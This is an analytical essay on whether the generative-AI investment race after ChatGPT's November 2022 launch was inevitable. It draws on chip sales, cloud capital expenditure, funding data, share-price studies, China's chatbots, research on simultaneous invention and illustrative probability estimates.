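Nvidia's results show no rush to buy chips before ChatGPT. In the quarter that ended on 30 October 2022, it sold $3.8 billion worth of products for data centres, 31 percent more than a year earlier but hardly more than in the previous quarter. Its total revenue fell by 17 percent from a year earlier because people were buying fewer graphics cards for games. Benaich and Hogarth found that Nvidia still dominated AI hardware despite investments by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and various start-ups.

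Meta seems at first to provide stronger evidence. On 26 October it told investors to expect capital expenditure of $34–39 billion in 2023, up from $32–33 billion in 2022. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, in this case mostly data centres, servers and network equipment. Meta said that AI capacity accounted for "substantially all" of the growth. Measured between the midpoints of the two ranges, the increase was about $4 billion, more than three times the total of all six funding rounds.

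But Meta wanted the extra computers mainly to choose which videos and posts to show people and to target advertisements, not to run a chatbot. It also cut its spending plans for 2023. It lowered the top of the range to $37 billion on 9 November, then cut the whole range to $30–33 billion in February 2023, when it switched to a cheaper data centre design. Meta spent about $28 billion that year, less than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had come out in the meantime.

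Mark Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Meta had fallen behind on short videos partly because it had too few GPUs, and had then ordered twice as many as it needed in case something else came along. Meta later used those chips to help train language models. Its spending in 2022 therefore made it easier to join a race, but does not show that Meta expected one.

### The downturn

Almost everything else in the technology business was getting worse. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, had fallen by about 30 percent since the start of the year. The Federal Reserve had raised its main interest rate from nearly zero in March to between 3.75 and 4 percent in November. Higher rates especially hurt young companies, because most of their profits are far in the future. The prospect of $100 in ten years is worth about $90 to an investor who could earn 1 percent a year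 elsewhere, but only about $68 to one who could earn 4 percent.

Venture funding fell in 2022. Crunchbase, which tracks it, counted $81 billion worldwide in the third quarter, less than half as much as a year earlier. Large companies were also cutting jobs. Meta laid off 11,000 people on 9 November, and a week later Amazon began cuts that fell heavily on the division behind its voice assistant, Alexa. Alexa had been in homes for eight years and had never made much money, so the most familiar example of talking to a computer was discouraging.

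Investors were also punishing large companies for spending. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter owned Meta shares, published an open letter asking Meta to cut its capital expenditure by at least $5 billion a year. Two days later Meta announced its 2023 plans, and the next day its shares lost almost a quarter of their value. Investors disliked Meta's spending on virtual reality even more, so they were not reacting only to its spending on AI. Still, the fall would have made it harder for a chief executive to announce a huge budget for language models the following week.

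### A boom waiting for a trigger?

The downturn can support either side of the argument. Stability AI and Jasper each reached a valuation of at least $1 billion in one of the worst markets for start-ups in a decade, which suggests that investors were unusually enthusiastic about generative AI. Venture capital firms also needed somewhere to invest the money they were no longer putting into other technology, and Sequoia was already pointing founders towards generative AI. But the sums were tiny by the industry's standards. Meta alone spent as much as the six rounds combined about every two weeks.

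Unlike large companies, venture capital investors were already looking for a reason to spend on generative AI on 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT's release, and they had a theory about why they should. Their interest would probably have kept growing in 2023 as Copilot, Jasper and the image generators gained customers. It seems likely that start-ups would have boomed even without a popular chatbot, though perhaps on a much smaller scale and more slowly.

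Apart from Microsoft, which was negotiating its investment in OpenAI, the large companies did not share this eagerness. Google held its models back, Meta was under pressure to cut costs, and Amazon was shrinking the team behind its assistant. The success of DALL-E and Copilot had not changed their minds, and another image generator or writing tool probably wouldn't have either. They needed to see a product that threatened their business or that a very large number of people used. So the conditions of late 2022 favoured a race only if a product succeeded on the scale of ChatGPT, whether then or a few months later.

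A delay of two years would have been riskier, especially for start-ups that trained their own large models. Their training costs were rising, and Anthropic had just lost its main backer when FTX collapsed. If investors had lost enthusiasm before one of these start-ups had a successful product, some would have had to sell to a larger company or stop training models. Copilot and Jasper could have continued because they already had paying customers.

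## The investment surge after ChatGPT

Six prominent generative AI companies raised about $1.2 billion in total in 2022. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that four years later, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in three months. A shock could produce such an increase, but so could steady growth in which the sum quadrupled every year. To judge the launch's effect, we need to know whether growth sped up, and when. A break in the trend around November 2022 would suggest that something new happened, rather than that existing momentum continued.

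### Computing power used for training

The research group Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations companies use to train their models. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that this number grew about 4.1-fold a year among notable models from 2010 to May 2024. For models published after February 2022 the estimate is 4.4-fold, but there were so few of them that the true rate could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. The clearest changes came earlier, when growth slowed among the largest models around 2018 and among the largest language models around 2020, after the language models had caught up with the biggest systems of other kinds.

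Epoch AI also checked whether someone could have predicted the models of 2023 from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after training it with about 3 × 10²³ operations.

| | Predicted at 4-fold a year | Predicted at 5-fold a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, so the launch cannot have affected that model's size. It could have affected the size of Gemini Ultra, which Google announced a year into the race, after the code red and the merger of its two laboratories. But Gemini Ultra was still about as large as the old trend implied.

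One result in the analysis seems to point the other way. When Epoch AI allowed for a sudden jump in the trend for notable language models, the best-fitting date for the jump was November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. But the plausible dates ran from January 2018 to November 2023, and the plausible growth rates after the jump ran from about 4-fold to almost 10,000-fold a year. The curve with a jump also did worse than a plain exponential on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Epoch AI kept the plain exponential, and the match with ChatGPT's release is probably a coincidence.

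Later data show similar growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated that November, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs 3.5-fold a year. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 times as many as GPT-4, which works out at fourfold growth a year.

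Training compute shows no visible break at the launch, which is the best statistical evidence for momentum. But a steady trend can depend on rising spending. If costs rise 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a training run would go from $50 million in 2022 to $7.5 billion in 2026. OpenAI, with revenue of under $30 million in 2022, could not have paid for that without a boom. Large companies could have kept the trend going for a while. Dario Amodei put the cost of leading models begun in 2024 at about $1 billion, less than 1 percent of the big cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2022. After that, compute probably stayed on trend only because investment rose above its own earlier trend.

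### Private investment, data centres and chips

The money followed a much less even path.

| Billions of dollars | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies | 145 | 113 | 104 | 151 | 345 | not yet known |
| Capital expenditure of the big cloud companies | 131 | 159 | 154 | 241 | 416 | 720–740 planned |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue, August to October | 2.9 | 3.8 | 14.5 | 30.8 | 51.2 | 107.6 |

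The first row comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), and covers companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. In the first year after ChatGPT's launch, private investment in AI fell by 8 percent. But the 2024 edition reported $25.2 billion of private investment in generative AI during 2023, nearly eight times as much as in 2022. Funding for all other AI must therefore have fallen by more than a quarter. Investors in 2023 were mostly moving money to generative AI from other areas, such as self-driving cars and medical software, rather than bringing new money into the field.

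Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI equals two-fifths of that $25.2 billion. The two companies had been negotiating since the summer of 2022, so if Stanford's figure includes the deal, a large part of the apparent jump was under way before ChatGPT's launch. Without the deal, investment in generative AI would still have grown almost fivefold.

A larger increase came in 2025, when private investment in generative AI more than tripled to $170.9 billion. (Stanford revises its figures between editions, so yearly totals from different editions are not exactly comparable.) Two funding rounds announced that year, $40 billion for OpenAI and $13 billion for Anthropic, were equal to nearly a third of the total. By then, the surge came more from a few companies raising amounts unprecedented for private companies than from a wave of start-ups.

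The cloud companies' combined capital expenditure did not rise after ChatGPT's release until 2024. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $159 billion in 2022, dipping slightly in 2023, and then growing by more than half in each of the next two years. According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, Microsoft raised its spending by 45 percent in 2023, while Amazon's cloud division cut its spending for the first time and Meta also made cuts. Google had been holding its spending down for several years and accelerated only in 2024, more than a year after its code red.

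This order makes sense if access to OpenAI mattered more than the public excitement. Everyone could see ChatGPT's success, but Microsoft was the company that had to supply its computers, under a deal that predated the launch. The others needed longer to decide what to build and then build it. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so some decisions from early 2023 would have affected spending only in 2024 or 2025.

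The rise in capital expenditure above its earlier trend is also smaller than it looks. Between 2020 and 2022 the cloud companies' spending grew by 28 percent a year. At that rate it would have reached about $430 billion in 2026, against the $720–740 billion they now plan, according to Fitzgerald. But that rate is a generous baseline, since people worked and shopped from home during the pandemic and needed more cloud computing. The dip in spending in 2023 suggests that the earlier growth would not have continued.

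Nvidia's data-centre revenue changed most abruptly. It had hardly grown in the last quarter before ChatGPT's launch, and in the three months to April 2023 it was still only about $4.3 billion. Nvidia (2023) reported that it rose 141 percent in the next quarter, to $10.3 billion. By the autumn it was nearly four times as high as a year earlier. If it had kept growing at the autumn 2022 rate of 31 percent a year, it would have reached about $11 billion in the quarter to October 2026, rather than the $107.6 billion Nvidia reported.

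The cloud companies' total spending was flat in 2023 while Nvidia's sales to data centres multiplied. The cloud companies bought roughly half of what Nvidia sold for data centres in early 2024, so they must have been diverting money from ordinary servers and buildings to AI chips. Start-up investors were making a similar switch. The race mainly redirected existing budgets in its first year and began to make them much larger only in 2024.

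### Other explanations for the break

A break in 2023 doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused it, because several other things happened within a few months.

GPT-4's effect on investment is the hardest to separate from ChatGPT's. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, just before the quarter in which Nvidia's sales jumped. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports that capital expenditure at five companies, including the software firm Oracle, has grown 70 percent a year since that release. This starting point doesn't show that GPT-4 began the growth, but yearly spending figures would look much the same whichever release had started it. Nvidia's quarterly figures slightly favour ChatGPT, because advanced chips take months to make and customers had probably ordered many of those delivered between May and July before they had seen GPT-4. Microsoft is an exception,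 as it had been working with GPT-4 since the summer of 2022.

Nvidia's new H100 chip also reached customers in quantity during 2023. A new generation usually raises sales, and a more expensive chip raises revenue even if the number sold stays the same. Some customers would have bought H100s that year without the chatbot craze, but a better chip is unlikely to explain why customers more than doubled their purchases in a single quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since, even though Nvidia has released further generations.

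The Federal Reserve kept raising its main interest rate until July 2023, when it reached 5.25 to 5.5 percent, and did not lower it until September 2024. Higher rates should have discouraged investment, so they do not explain the boom, and the effect of AI in 2023 may have been larger than the raw figures indicate. The rate cuts that began in 2024 could have helped the second, larger wave of spending.

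The end of the 2022 downturn also accounts for some of the growth, which looks more impressive than it is because spending was recovering from a low point. According to Platformonomics, Google had put off its usual replacement of old equipment, so part of its 63 percent increase in 2024 was probably overdue. Meta would also have had to catch up at some point after cutting its spending in 2023.

None of these factors could easily have produced the jump in Nvidia's sales without a sudden increase in demand for AI. But the figures can't show whether that demand required the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If OpenAI had released its first popular chatbot with GPT-4 in March 2023, Nvidia's jump would probably have come one or two quarters later, and yearly capital expenditure might have been almost the same. If Nvidia's order books showed a surge in December 2022 and January 2023 from companies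 that had no early access to GPT-4, that would be strong evidence that ChatGPT itself changed their plans.

### What share prices show

Share prices react within days, so in principle they can separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of events a few months later. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023), the best-known attempt to do this, examines whether investors put a higher value on companies whose employees do work that AI could take over or speed up.

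The economists began with 19,265 tasks that make up American jobs, such as drafting a contract or repairing an engine, and used ChatGPT itself to rate which ones a language model could help with. According to the summary in Mirova's *Generative AI and Firm Values*, 14 percent of the tasks were directly exposed. The economists then scored each occupation by its tasks, and each company by the occupations of its staff. They used these scores to calculate the return on an imaginary portfolio, called "Artificial Minus Human", that bought shares in the most exposed companies and bet against the least exposed. A general rise in the market affects both halves of the portfolio, so its return measures the difference between the two groups.

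In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the portfolio gained 5 percent. *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the study, puts the gain at 0.44 percent a day, or about the same over ten trading days. The gain was larger for companies that owned a lot of data. The effect was separate from that of selling AI products, and *AI and Finance* (Eisfeldt and Schubert, 2024) stresses that it appeared in every industry. Eisfeldt and colleagues then examined hiring and profits after the launch and concluded that investors expected exposed companies to save on labour.

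For large, liquid shares, 5 percent in two weeks is a lot. It suggests that investors learned something from ChatGPT that they had not learned from GPT-3, Copilot or the playground, even though the technology was mostly old.

Other news also arrived during those two weeks, though. On the day of the launch, Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell said that smaller rate rises could begin in December, and the Nasdaq rose by more than 4 percent. Companies that employ many programmers and analysts tend to be more sensitive to interest rates than companies that employ many drivers and cooks. According to LeCompte's *Impact of AI on Stock Valuations*, the study compared companies within the same industry. This reduces the problem but may not remove it. The economists also chose their measure of exposure after seeing how popular ChatGPT had become.

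Even if ChatGPT caused the whole 5 percent, that figure measures expectations about companies that would *use* AI. The study was not designed to estimate how much more Google, Microsoft or Meta would spend to compete with each other. It also can't show whether investors would have reacted the same way to another chatbot three months later, though nothing in it suggests that they wouldn't have.

Pietrzak's *A trillion dollars race* examines American companies that mentioned ChatGPT in official filings between January and May 2023, and finds unusual gains for technology firms but not for banks or energy companies. This is weaker evidence than the response to ChatGPT's unexpected launch, because companies choose when to mention ChatGPT and may do so when they have other good news.

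Italy provides a better comparison, because its government didn't time its decision to suit any company. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered ChatGPT to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. *Boardwalk Empire* (2024), a review of generative AI's economic effects, reports that Italian shares lost between 1.3 and 1.8 percent relative to those of similar European companies in the following days, using windows of three, five and seven days. That seems too large a loss to be explained by the absence of one chatbot for a month. Investors may have feared stricter regulation in general, or reacted to unrelated Italian news.

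The broad rise in technology shares is even less useful as evidence. UCLA Anderson Review's *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market* noted that Nvidia's shares had gained 150 percent since ChatGPT's release and Meta's 142 percent. Nvidia's gain is obviously connected to AI, but Meta's followed mass layoffs and cuts to its spending plans, which investors had demanded before ChatGPT existed.

By 2026, investors were responding to growth in the use of AI as well as to new models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measured that growth with data from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many companies' models. It then ranked American companies by how closely their share prices moved with the growth. Buying the most exposed companies and betting against the least exposed earned about 0.60 percent a week. When the study left out the weeks in which a leading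 model came out, the return was still 0.34 percent, more than half the original figure.

### China as a test of how the race spread

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China. If the AI race came from technology that was maturing everywhere, Chinese companies might have started their own, but they should have followed ChatGPT if a race needed a demonstration to start.

Chinese labs had large language models before ChatGPT. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. That ratio overstates the difference between the two models, because Wu Dao used only a small part of its network for each word. In August 2022 researchers at Tsinghua University released GLM-130B, a model for Chinese and English with 130 billion parameters that anyone could download. They had trained it in about two months on 768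 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, had been developing its Ernie language models since 2019. None of these projects led to a popular chatbot or to a rush among Chinese competitors.

On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, new American export rules made it harder for Chinese groups to train large models. The rules extended the August ban on Nvidia's A100 and H100 to all chips above certain limits on both calculation speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then designed a version of the A100 with slower connections for Chinese customers, but the American government banned that too a year later. Chinese companies therefore entered the race with worse access to hardware than they had when the Tsinghua group trained GLM-130B.

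Chinese companies also entered the race. Baidu confirmed on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard, that it was preparing Ernie Bot. It presented the chatbot on 16 March, two days after GPT-4 came out. The demonstrations were recorded instead of live, and Baidu's shares fell sharply during the event. Alibaba and the image-recognition company SenseTime showed chatbots in April. At first only invited users could try Ernie Bot, and Baidu could not open it to the general public until 31 August, after the government approved it under new rules for generative AI.

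China's situation was therefore much like Google's. It had the models and the engineers, but no company tried to sell the public a general chatbot until an American one had succeeded, and then several did within months. This didn't require Chinese users to have access to ChatGPT, because Baidu's managers could read about it. This is evidence against the idea that capable models alone were enough to start a race. The evidence is imperfect because Chinese companies also had to worry about what a chatbot might say about politics, and the first to launch would have risked a conflict with the censors. The case also suggests that a popular American chatbot launched with GPT-4 would have had imitators in China just as quickly.

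The spending boom spread beyond the United States much less than the competition did. Stanford HAI counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, up 160 percent in a year, and $12.4 billion in China, up 32 percent. These figures leave out most state money, and Stanford cites an estimate that government funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Still, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which belongs to SpaceX.

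Chinese companies spent far less money and built models that were nearly as good. The chatbot from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store in January 2025. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*, which summarises the Stanford report, says that American and Chinese models repeatedly took the lead from each other after the start of that year. The Tsinghua group's work continued through the company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best downloadable model on Epoch's index of hacking ability in October 2026, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

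An AI race evidently did not have to cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. That scale reflects the wealth of a few American companies and the willingness of American investors to back them. A different beginning could have changed the scale of spending more easily than any other part of the outcome.

### The race in late 2026

Spending was still accelerating in autumn 2026. Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest spenders invested 84 percent more in the third quarter than a year earlier, and thinks spending will likely reach $1 trillion in 2027. The research firm CreditSights, cited by Silicon Canals, estimated that AI accounted for about 75 percent of the 2026 total, or some $540 billion. According to S&P Global (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle accounted for 13 percent of all capital expenditure by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30 percent in 2025. It reports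 that analysts expect their share to reach 52 percent by 2028.

Companies used to pay for such investments from their profits, and this is getting harder. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left over from their business after capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google had also promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years.

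They have borrowed to fill the gap. The Bank of England warned in November that this borrowing was adding to global financial risks, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The financing is circular when a chip maker or cloud company invests in an AI developer that then spends the money on the investor's chips or computers. If the developer gets into trouble, the investor loses both its shareholding and a customer.

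Anthropic has grown rapidly since it kept Claude to itself. Its filing for a share sale, dated 2 November, shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company made an operating loss of $567 million and had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

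Some AI company leaders say the race is going too fast. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). In November Amodei proposed laws that would, among other things, make a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The White House adviser David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies seek for their own benefit. Anthropic could certainly bear such rules more easily than a small competitor could. But the calls are also consistent with what Amodei said about the prisoner's dilemma in 2024.

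### What keeps it going

If OpenAI had closed ChatGPT in December 2026, the race would have continued, most obviously because customers now pay for the products. In 2022 companies had to guess whether people wanted chatbots, but in 2026 they were short of computers to serve them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an informal estimate that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing three- to fourfold.

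Competition also pushes spending up. Sundar Pichai has said that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Each company can reach that conclusion about itself, because it might lose its main business if it built too few data centres, while one it didn't need would only cost it some money. When they all do, total spending can exceed what customers will ever pay for, even though every decision looked prudent. Long contracts have a similar effect, because a company that has already promised to pay for chips and electricity for years saves little by dropping out.

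These forces would have operated the same way if Microsoft or Google had launched the first popular chatbot, but they don't protect the race from a loss of confidence. S&P Global describes an investment cycle that turns down when the next project no longer earns more than it costs to finance, and companies that rely on borrowing reach that point sooner than companies with spare cash. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a physical reason for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. Once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as the total supply. AI spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, so making the supply grow faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

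The strength of the race in 2026 is poor evidence that it was bound to start. In November 2022, Anthropic had no paying customers, OpenAI's revenue was tiny, and nobody had signed the contracts that now make it expensive to stop. Companies created most of these pressures after the launch, in response to ChatGPT and to each other. Before the launch, training compute was already growing, Microsoft had committed to OpenAI, and investors had begun to take an interest in generative AI. Those forces were enough to produce better models and probably another popular chatbot, but the spending of 2025 and 2026 also needed several years of commercial success.

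## How the cases compare: independence, delay and what would have differed

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, six other companies or laboratories had some kind of chatbot, and start-ups could pay to build one on an OpenAI model. Some were much closer than others to starting a race.

| Firm | Ready by November 2022 | What held it back | Dependence on OpenAI | Likely move without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
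| OpenAI | Chat model on GPT-3.5; GPT-4 trained | Doubts about demand; interest in specialised bots | Not applicable | Public chatbot one to four months later, probably with GPT-4 |
| Microsoft | Bing chatbot in trials, probably on GPT-4 | Accuracy; unfinished product | Complete, for the model | Launch in Bing between March and summer 2023 |
| Anthropic | Claude, used privately | Fear of starting a race | Founders came from there | Wait for a rival, or sell to businesses in 2023 or 2024 |
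| Google | LaMDA | Accuracy, reputation, search revenue | None for the model | Written answers in search, a better Assistant |
| DeepMind (owned by Google's parent) | Sparrow | Biases and errors; preference for research | Similar training method | Perhaps a trial for invited users |
| Meta | BlenderBot 3, public; Galactica, withdrawn | Weak general model, bad publicity | None for the model | More research demonstrations |
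| Character.AI | Public chatbot for role-play | Nothing | None for the model | Growth as entertainment |
| Start-ups using OpenAI's API | Rented models | OpenAI released the best one only days before ChatGPT | Complete | A fair imitation of ChatGPT by early 2023 |

Only OpenAI and Microsoft were preparing to offer the public an all-purpose chatbot in the first half of 2023, and both needed GPT-4 for it. Meta and Character.AI had already launched chatbots without provoking a response from competitors. Far fewer companies could therefore have started the race on their own than had working chatbots.

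### Shared people and shared research

Many of the people who built these chatbots had worked together. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. One of them, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2026) that he and his colleagues had tried to convince OpenAI's leaders of the scaling laws, the finding that language models get much better as they grow and train on more data with more computing power. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI had gone down the same path, Amodei replied, "we succeeded." The people who persuaded OpenAI then founded Anthropic, so the two companies did not come separately to the belief that led them both to build very large models.

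RLHF also has a common source. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way to train AI on human preferences. The training methods behind ChatGPT, Claude and Sparrow all built on that work. Character.AI's founders came from Google, which also developed the Transformer, the architecture the whole industry used.

The effect of such contacts is hard to measure because companies rarely record who talked to whom. Mobile phone standards are an exception. Engineers from competing companies meet about every two months to agree on them, and the organisers publish the documents and attendance lists. *The determinants of parallel invention* (Kang and Bekkers, 2022) uses the records of 77 meetings, attended by 939 people from 53 companies, and compares the patents that the companies filed afterwards. Companies that had received the same information were more likely to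 file similar patents. The effect was stronger when the inventors had attended the same meeting, which raised the likelihood of similar inventions up to fivefold, though still only to about 2.3 percent. Some of this may reflect engineers choosing meetings on problems they were already working on. Still, AI laboratories in 2022 shared papers, staff and gossip, and these contacts probably made their products more alike than separate work would have.

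Several similar projects are good evidence that an event was bound to happen only if the projects are independent of each other. Bing and an OpenAI chatbot that both used GPT-4 would have relied on the same model, so the second product would have added no evidence that somebody could build such a model.

How much a shared cause matters depends on what we imagine removing. Without the launch of 30 November, the Transformer, RLHF and OpenAI would all still have existed. Anyone could have used the published research, which gives us reason to expect another chatbot soon, but little reason to think the race would have come if OpenAI or Google's research had never existed. Shared causes also mean that one piece of bad luck, such as a serious flaw in GPT-4, could have stopped several launches at once.

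Companies that wait for each other are even weaker backups, because they can all end up waiting and none of them launches. Anthropic wanted someone else to go first, and Google had good business reasons to prefer the same. Ten more companies with that policy would not have made a first launch more likely, but they would have made a race almost certain once anyone had launched.

### Simultaneous invention

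Sociologists have argued for a century that inventions rarely depend on one person. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery that only one person made is the exception that needs explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished. Other scientists rediscovered them without knowing of his work.

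The law professor Mark Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, extends the argument to the most famous inventions. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day, and several Americans developed steamboats before Robert Fulton got the credit. Lemley says such coincidences happen because many people try to satisfy a new demand at once, a component suddenly becomes cheap enough to use, or inventors who share the same knowledge tend to take the same next step. The last two reasons fit 2022 well, since anyone with enough money could rent the computers and the methods were in published papers. John Howells and Ron Katznelson wrote a detailed rebuttal of Lemley's history, and he replied in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that they had relied on personal attacks.

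But a list of coincidences can't show how common they are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies of whole fields instead of famous cases. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every finished protein model in one database, more than one team had independently worked out the structure for 2.9 percent of proteins. A 1966 survey of scientists implied a similar rate. If the chance that somebody else makes a given discovery is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody else makes it in twenty years is 0.98²⁰ to 0.97²⁰, or 67 to 54 percent.

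Important ideas, such as the most promising proteins, attract far more teams, and Clancy calculates that a 10 percent yearly chance of discovery would cut the risk of a twenty-year gap to 12 percent. Brian Potter reached a higher figure for major inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He examined about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had described a workable design or tried to build one, and in 72 cases more than one had succeeded or come close. Potter tried to leave out copies, but admits that this was often a matter of judgement. Thomas Hancock, for instance, developed his process for hardening rubber after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

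Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the assumption of independence statistically. If scientists made each discovery separately and at the same average rate, the number of discoverers per discovery would follow a Poisson distribution, and discoveries made by many people would be very rare. In all four of their datasets, including Merton's own list, such discoveries were much more common than the distribution predicts. They conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples, but not independent ones. The pattern could also arise because some problems attract more people, as Clancy's protein data suggest. Li and colleagues still regard breakthroughs as inevitable under the right conditions, and think that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when they happen.

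This research supports the view that somebody else would have built a good chatbot, and several companies had done so by November 2022. It is less useful for judging the launch. Putting an old model on a free web page wasn't an invention, and few people at OpenAI thought it important. Clancy argues that important ideas are most likely to be missed when they don't look promising beforehand, because few people pursue them. ChatGPT fits that description, since neither its makers nor investors like Sequoia foresaw its success. Potter is less worried about such ideas. His sample includes inventions whose importance people saw only later, and multiples were still common, though he calls this weak evidence.

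GPT-4 was different, because its importance was obvious beforehand. The companies eager to sell it didn't need to see any special promise in chat.

Lemley also suggests that fear of losing a race makes inventors work faster than hope of reward alone would. OpenAI's rush in November 2022 is a good example, even though Anthropic wasn't racing. Contact between companies makes similar projects weaker evidence of inevitability, but it can also make a launch happen sooner, since a company that hears about a competitor may hurry.

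### How long the wait might have been

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Suppose three companies could each launch a popular chatbot at a constant rate of 0.05 launches a month, or roughly a 5 percent chance in any month, and none affects the others. Their rates add up to 0.15 a month, so the average wait for the first launch is 1/0.15, or about 6.7 months. The chance that nobody has launched after *t* months is e^(−0.15*t*). After a year it is e^(−1.8), or about 17 percent.

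If all three instead need the same model from the same supplier and can launch only when it is ready, they count as one source with a rate of 0.05.

| Independent sources | Average wait | Chance of no launch within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 6.7 months | 17% |
| Two | 10 months | 30% |
| One | 20 months | 55% |

An observer would see three companies with chatbots in every row. Treating them as three independent sources when they are one makes the expected wait look a third as long as it is.

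The real companies did not have equal or constant rates. Anthropic's was close to zero until another company launched, then rose sharply. A nine in ten chance that OpenAI or Microsoft would launch by the end of June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's actual release, corresponds to a combined rate of about 0.33 a month and an average wait of three months. One source that is nearly ready therefore makes an early launch more likely than three slow ones do. The case for an early replacement depends mainly on how close GPT-4 was to release, and would be much weaker if OpenAI had not yet trained it.

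### From a launch to a race

A race on the scale of the real one needed a launch, a strong public reaction and a surge of investment, each of which made the next more likely. BlenderBot and Character.AI both launched without starting such a race. As another illustration, suppose there was a 0.9 chance of another major launch within a year, a 0.6 chance that the public would then react about as strongly as it did to ChatGPT, and, if it did, a 0.8 chance that investors and rival companies would respond on a similar scale. The chance of all three would then be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43.

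Each step looks more likely than not, but multiplying their probabilities gives the whole sequence slightly less than an even chance. People who call the race overdetermined often have good evidence that the launch would have happened anyway, but they treat it as evidence for everything that followed. Multiplying the probabilities can also understate the chance of a race, because it counts only one route to it.

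If Bing's chatbot had put people off, OpenAI could still have tried again with its own version of GPT-4. If each attempt had an independent 0.6 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 0.84, and the final figure would rise from 0.43 to 0.60. That figure is too high, because the public's response to the first attempt would probably affect the second. Investors might also have responded without a public craze, for example because businesses were buying a great deal of AI software. If the chance of that was 0.2 whenever a launch failed to excite the public, the original 0.43 would rise to 0.50.

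The figure of 0.6 is the least certain, because only one of the chatbots released in 2022 caused a craze. Raising it to 0.8 increases the original result to 0.58, and lowering it to 0.4 reduces the result to 0.29. Much of the remaining probability covers AI races that began later, grew more slowly or stayed mostly among companies selling to other companies.

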